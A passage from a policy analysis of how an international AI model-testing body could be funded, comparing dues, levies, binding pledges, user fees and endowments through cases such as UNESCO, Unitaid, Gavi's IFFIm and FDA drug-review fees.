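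Money from technology companies would compete less directly with food and medicine, because most of it would not otherwise have gone to aid. But Guterres expects most of the funding to come from governments and philanthropists, many of whom already pay for food and medicine. AI might make health spending more effective. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have committed $50 million to an AI project in Rwandan clinics, and a careful evaluation could show whether these tools help patients enough to justify the cost.

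### Dependence on technology companies

McNeil objects that a fund supported by large technology companies could deepen poor countries' dependence on them. A country might build its own data centre and still need Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models, so it would gain access to AI but not much control over it.

Supporters of the United Nations proposal can point out that the fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and would try to keep commercial interests from unduly influencing the advisory group. The proposal also favours open-source models, which recipients can adapt themselves. But it suggests that companies might provide services cheaply in exchange for access to new markets and talent. A ministry that relied on a company's free computing power might then hesitate to publish a test showing that the company's model was unsafe.

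### Duplication and time

The proposed fund would be one of several AI funding initiatives. African leaders resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion AI fund, and the African Development Bank and the UN's development programme launched another initiative, AI 10 Billion, in February 2026. The United Nations report warns that new funds could compete with one another and duplicate administrative work.

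Guterres answers that a global fund would reach countries missed by the schemes announced so far. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from those schemes. He also proposed a quarterly forum where donors would compare plans while keeping control of their own money.

Some of the competing money may never appear. According to Guterres's report, several announcements did not identify who would pay. Eight months after the launch of AI 10 Billion, UNDP (2026) was still describing efforts to move it "from launch to delivery". A donor forum would be useful even without a new fund, because it could show which schemes had money.

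A short life may be a bigger problem for the fund. The white paper by the Emirates Foundation and the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, as described by Khaleej Times, says that institutions can take a decade to build while most grants last one to three years. Guterres suggested that his fund could also be temporary, with a plan to close once it met its goals. But his report also says that AI skills need constant updating and therefore continuing investment.

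He expects countries that reach tier 1 to get development loans more easily. That could work for a data centre that charges its users. A government team that tests AI models has no income to repay a loan, so it would need funding from the national budget before the grants ended.

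## Funding arrangements built to survive a donor's exit

AI testers need salaries every year, including after a donor leaves. Governments and charities have tried to secure this income through compulsory dues, taxes, binding pledges, fees and endowments. Each method has since faced a hostile government, a missing payer or poor investment returns, so there is some evidence of how well it lasts.

### A body that costs $100 million a year

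Suppose a new AI testing body costs $100 million a year and one donor pays for everything. If the donor has a 15% chance of leaving each year and never comes back, then after six years there is about a 38% chance (0.85⁶) that the donor is still paying and a 62% chance that the body has no money.

Suppose five donors pay $20 million each, and each has the same 15% chance of leaving each year, whatever the others do. Expected funding after six years is still 38% of the budget, but the chance that all five have left is only about 9% (0.62⁵), and there is a 62% chance that at least two remain, leaving $40 million or more. Having several donors therefore makes the body more likely to survive, but it will almost certainly have to shrink, because the chance that all five are still paying is less than 1%.

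This protection depends on donors leaving for separate reasons. If one political shock drives them all out together, the chance of losing all funding goes back to 62%. Even a small shared risk weakens the protection considerably. If there is a 5% chance each year of an event that makes every donor leave, and each donor's total annual risk of leaving is still 15%, the chance of losing all funding is about 29%. The five largest aid donors all made cuts in 2025, so a new body should not assume that its donors are independent.

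### Dues: UNESCO without the United States

In 2011 the American share of UNESCO's dues was 22%. When UNESCO's members admitted Palestine on 31 October that year, the United States stopped paying at once. American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to UN bodies that admit Palestine, regardless of what officials in Washington think of those bodies' work. UNESCO (2011) announced an immediate shortfall of $65 million and a 22% gap in its $653 million budget for 2012–2013.

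UNESCO survived because most other members kept paying. But its director-general, Irina Bokova, said in an interview published by Skift that it had cancelled projects and left 336 jobs unfilled, about 15% of its workforce. She had raised $69 million in emergency gifts. DW's *Own goal for the USA?* reports that Saudi Arabia and Norway gave $20 million each. The gifts replaced roughly a third of what UNESCO expected to lose by the end of 2013. To replace all of it, the other members would have had to raise their dues by about 28%.

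UNESCO could do little to make the United States pay. The main penalty was the loss of its vote in 2013, according to NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO* (2025). But unpaid dues remain a debt, and when the Biden administration rejoined in 2023, it agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears. That is an advantage over a voluntary pledge, which a new government can drop, but the money came too late for the cancelled projects.

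Large contributors to UNESCO can gain influence even though their dues do not give them extra votes. The National (2025) quotes Senator Jeanne Shaheen as saying that China became the largest contributor and increased its staff at the agency after the United States withdrew during President Trump's first term. The Biden administration rejoined partly to counter this, so fear of a rival's influence can bring a donor back.

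In July 2025 the United States announced it would leave UNESCO again. TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history* reports that the State Department objected to Palestine's membership and to a "globalist, ideological agenda". Bokova's successor, Audrey Azoulay, said UNESCO was now "better protected in financial terms" because American money made up only 8% of its budget, according to UN News (2025). IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes this as protection against "America risk".

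UNESCO had become less dependent on the United States largely by attracting voluntary gifts, but this protects it less than it seems to, because those donors can leave without owing anything. The United States expected to pay $75 million in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine (2025). If that was 8% of UNESCO's income, the total was about $940 million. But if it was still about 22% of members' dues, the dues came to only about $340 million.

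A country may also withhold money from a body it considers useful. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, discusses reported limits on American funding for two international non-proliferation agencies. The State Department had said that both agencies directly advanced American national security.

### Levies on airline tickets and shipping

Unitaid, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gets much of its money from a tax on airline tickets. Airlines add a small charge to each ticket sold in a participating country, more for business and first class, and pass the money to the government. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that France raised about €370 million from the tax in 2023 and passed €210 million of it to Unitaid.

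A worldwide tax would need most countries to agree to it or to let an international body impose it. Brookings (2016) points out that no such tax has ever won global support. The airline ticket levy avoided this problem because each government could adopt it separately. According to Silverman, France introduced its own before Unitaid's launch. Leading Group (2023) lists Chile, South Korea and six African countries among those that followed, so some countries that usually received aid became donors.

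The levy's main advantage is that it continues until someone repeals it, whereas a government has to find money for a grant in each budget. Ticket revenue can still fall, as it did when COVID-19 grounded flights, and a parliament can keep the tax but spend the money on something else. Friends of the Global Fund Europe (2025), a group that campaigns for health funding, is therefore too optimistic in calling the French revenue predictable and free from short-term budget pressure.

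Unitaid remains heavily dependent on France. It warned in an earlier appeal, *MORE COUNTRIES SHOULD APPLY SOLIDARITY AIR LEVY*, that its funding was not predictable enough and that potential new members were delaying the levy. Passengers who pay the levy have no control over how Unitaid spends their money. The governments that collect it have more influence, and Marisol Touraine, a former French health minister, has chaired Unitaid's board.

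The proposed charge on shipping emissions needed much wider agreement. Ships would pay for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit that tightened over time. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping regulator, backed the plan by 63 votes to 16. *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) puts the expected revenue at up to $15 billion a year from 2030.

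Before the IMO met to adopt the plan that October, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, port taxes, sanctions and visa restrictions. Members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. Even a vote to adopt the plan might not have been enough, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn such a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries, opposed the charge.

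The extra year did not produce a deal. Observers of the September talks thought at least two-thirds of governments supported a central charge, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But the fund that would receive the money remained a major source of opposition. Japan suggested letting shipowners direct their own contributions, but other delegations firmly rejected this.

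The next talks ended in early December 2026, again without a decision. The United States and Saudi Arabia still opposed any compulsory price, and governments will try again in April 2027. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* says the charge cannot now begin before 2029. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Tuvalu might take the issue to the International Court of Justice.

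The shipping industry was not the main obstacle. The International Chamber of Shipping wanted common rules so that owners would know which ships and fuels to invest in. AI companies might likewise accept a worldwide charge that applied to all their competitors, but their support would not overcome American opposition.

One compulsory international levy on industry works. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in 1967, governments set up funds to compensate victims of oil spills. Any company in a member country that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute. Franczak and Abrar think the industry accepted the levy partly because the rules also capped shipowners' liability and made claims more predictable. The United States never joined and has its own fund, so the system has run without American money. AI laboratories might accept a levy in return for a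 similar cap on liability, but the cap would give them less reason to prevent accidents.

### Ordinary and binding pledges

Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, relies on both ordinary pledges and legally binding ones, and both were tested in 2025.

Donors make most of their pledges to Gavi at replenishments every five years. At the June 2025 conference, the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, criticised Gavi's record on vaccine safety and withdrew support until it had "re-earned the public trust". GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* reports that the United States, until then a big donor, gave nothing that year. Gavi secured about $9 billion towards its $11.9 billion target and settled on a budget of $10 billion, 16% less than it had planned.

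A replenishment, in which donors pledge money for several years at a time, helps them coordinate their commitments but also gives them a regular opportunity to leave or set new conditions. It can raise more money even when aid is falling. In late 2025 the African Development Fund, which supports 37 low-income countries, raised a record $11 billion, up from $8.9 billion in the previous round, according to Devex's *African Development Fund's $11B reveals new donor dynamics*.

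Gavi also receives money from the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), founded in 2006. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay IFFIm fixed sums, often over 20 years or more. IFFIm sells bonds, passes the proceeds to Gavi and repays investors as the governments pay. According to IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*, it has no employees and pays the World Bank to manage its finances. IFFIm has sold more than $10 billion of bonds and supplied about a sixth of Gavi's budget.

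The credit-rating agency Fitch (2026) found that IFFIm's donors had paid their pledges consistently and on time. Britain, the largest donor, has cut its aid budget twice since 2020, but it is still legally bound to pay its IFFIm pledges, so the cuts must fall on aid it has not legally promised.

Donors may withhold part of a pledged payment only if countries that receive Gavi's help fall behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund. Moody's, in *International Finance Facility for Immunisation* (2025), considers a large reduction of this kind unlikely. It is more concerned that Britain, Norway and the Netherlands account for 68% of the pledges. IFFIm keeps enough cash to cover a year of debt payments, so a late payment from one government would not immediately cause a default.

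Governments can decline to sign another pledge. By mid-2026, five existing donors had promised the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) a further $767 million, but France was not among the five that Moody's counted in October 2025. IFFIm is reviewing its future. Signing a 20-year pledge also means a donor can no longer threaten each year to withhold the money, which may explain why most aid is still not binding.

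Guterres has suggested similar bonds for AI. If governments promised an AI body $100 million a year for 20 years, the payments would be worth about $1.36 billion today at 4% interest. At the end of 2024, IFFIm could borrow up to 73.5% of the value of its pledges. With the same limit, the AI body could raise about $1 billion at once. This could pay for a large computing centre, but borrowing would be a poor way to pay testers, because the body would owe interest and have less income left for salaries later. Binding pledges would protect those salaries without bonds.

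### User fees and American drug reviews

An international body can also charge for its services. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets about 95% of its income from fees, mostly for handling international patent applications. Inventors pay because filing through one system is easier than applying separately in many countries. Few AI laboratories would pay for an unwelcome safety test unless they needed it to sell their products.

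The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has that kind of leverage. In 1992 Congress allowed it to charge drug companies for reviewing new medicines, after complaints that a shortage of reviewers was delaying treatment. In return, the FDA agreed to target dates for finishing its reviews. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and industry fees fund about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

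The typical time to approve a standard new drug roughly halved between 1993 and 2001, after the FDA used the fees to hire more reviewers. Approval times had begun to fall before the fees, so the fees probably do not explain all of the improvement.

The evidence on independence is less clear. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely than other drugs to need serious safety warnings later or to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and other researchers found no general rise in safety withdrawals after the fees began. If Carpenter was right, the danger came from rushing to meet a deadline rather than from the payments themselves, although the companies had wanted the deadlines in return for paying.

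Drug companies cannot withhold their fees over a decision they dislike. But they gain influence over the review process, because the FDA negotiates its targets with industry before Congress renews the programme every five years. Congress can also let the fees lapse. In 2022 it renewed them on the day they were due to expire, and they next need renewal in September 2027.

The FDA still depends on the ordinary government budget even though it collects fees. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, it continued existing reviews with fees it had saved but could not accept new applications that required a fee.

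An AI body that evaluated 20 models a year would need to raise $100 million by charging $5 million per model, which is close to the price of an American drug review. A flat fee would be small for a leading laboratory but could keep smaller companies out. Fees based on revenue would be fairer, but the body might then depend on two or three laboratories for most of its income. It could reduce their influence by pooling the fees and spending them under a budget fixed several years ahead.

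### Endowments

An endowment lets a body fund its work from investment returns. To spend $100 million a year at a 4% annual draw, it needs an endowment of $2.5 billion, about two and a half times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

An endowment protects recipients from a donor's exit, but poor investment returns can still force cuts. Alfred Nobel left most of his fortune to fund the Nobel Prizes when he died in 1896, and no donor can now take the money back. But in 2012 the Nobel Foundation reduced each prize from 10 million to 8 million Swedish kronor because it had been spending more than its investments could support. It restored the prizes to 10 million in 2020.

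Nobel's will also still determines what the money is for. It named five subjects, and when Sweden's central bank wanted to add an economics prize in 1968, the bank provided separate money. An AI endowment with equally narrow rules might keep paying for one type of test long after the tests had become useless. Rules that are too loose would let future trustees spend the money on something else.

A temporary endowment would be cheaper. At a 4% return, about $811 million would pay $100 million a year for ten years. This could suit a donor who thought the next decade was especially dangerous and expected governments to take over the funding afterwards. If the donor gave shares in an AI laboratory, the endowment should sell them, or the testers' income would depend on the share price of a company they were testing.

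### What would work for AI

| Arrangement | One way to raise $100 million a year | Who could still stop the money | Is American consent necessary? | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Members pay shares, the largest paying $22 million | Each member, for its own share | Only for the American share | Only if members agree to it |
| National levies | 0.1% of $100 billion in taxable revenue | Each country's parliament | No, but the United States could retaliate | No |
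| Worldwide levy | The same | A large enough group of states | In practice, probably | No |
| Binding pledges | Five governments promise $20 million each | Donors, when the pledges end | No | No |
| User fees | 20 evaluations at $5 million each | The legislature; laboratories, by leaving the market | No, if other countries' markets are large enough | Yes, if the law requires it before sale |
| Endowment | $2.5 billion at a 4% draw | Nobody, but losses could reduce it | No | No |

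A coalition could start most quickly with binding pledges. Britain, Japan, Canada and a few EU countries could sign for five or ten years without US approval. They could first fund testers for models whose weights are already public. They should stagger the end dates so that one bad year doesn't affect every pledge.

A levy would take longer because governments would have to decide what counts as AI revenue. Amazon's total revenue in 2025 was about seven times the $100 billion in the example, but most of it came from sources other than AI, such as retail. The United Nations has proposed a voluntary contribution of 0.01–0.05% of technology transactions. Raising $100 million this way would require $200 billion to $1 trillion in transactions, and any company could stop paying because the contribution would be voluntary.

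National levies on AI would mostly fall on American companies, so the United States might treat them as hostile taxes. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A coalition would be harder to intimidate than one country, but American threats also worked against the much larger group of governments that had supported the shipping charge.

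Money alone would not make a laboratory give testers access to its most advanced models. Of the arrangements in the table, only a fee attached to a compulsory evaluation before sale links payment to access.

The EU is the best-placed coalition to try funding evaluations through a fee on AI companies without American consent, since its AI Office can already demand access to models. The EU would still need a law requiring companies to have a model evaluated and pay the fee before selling it. Laboratories might respond by releasing some models late in Europe or not at all. They could also use a model internally without selling it, so the fee would give the EU no leverage over some of the models that evaluators most want to see.
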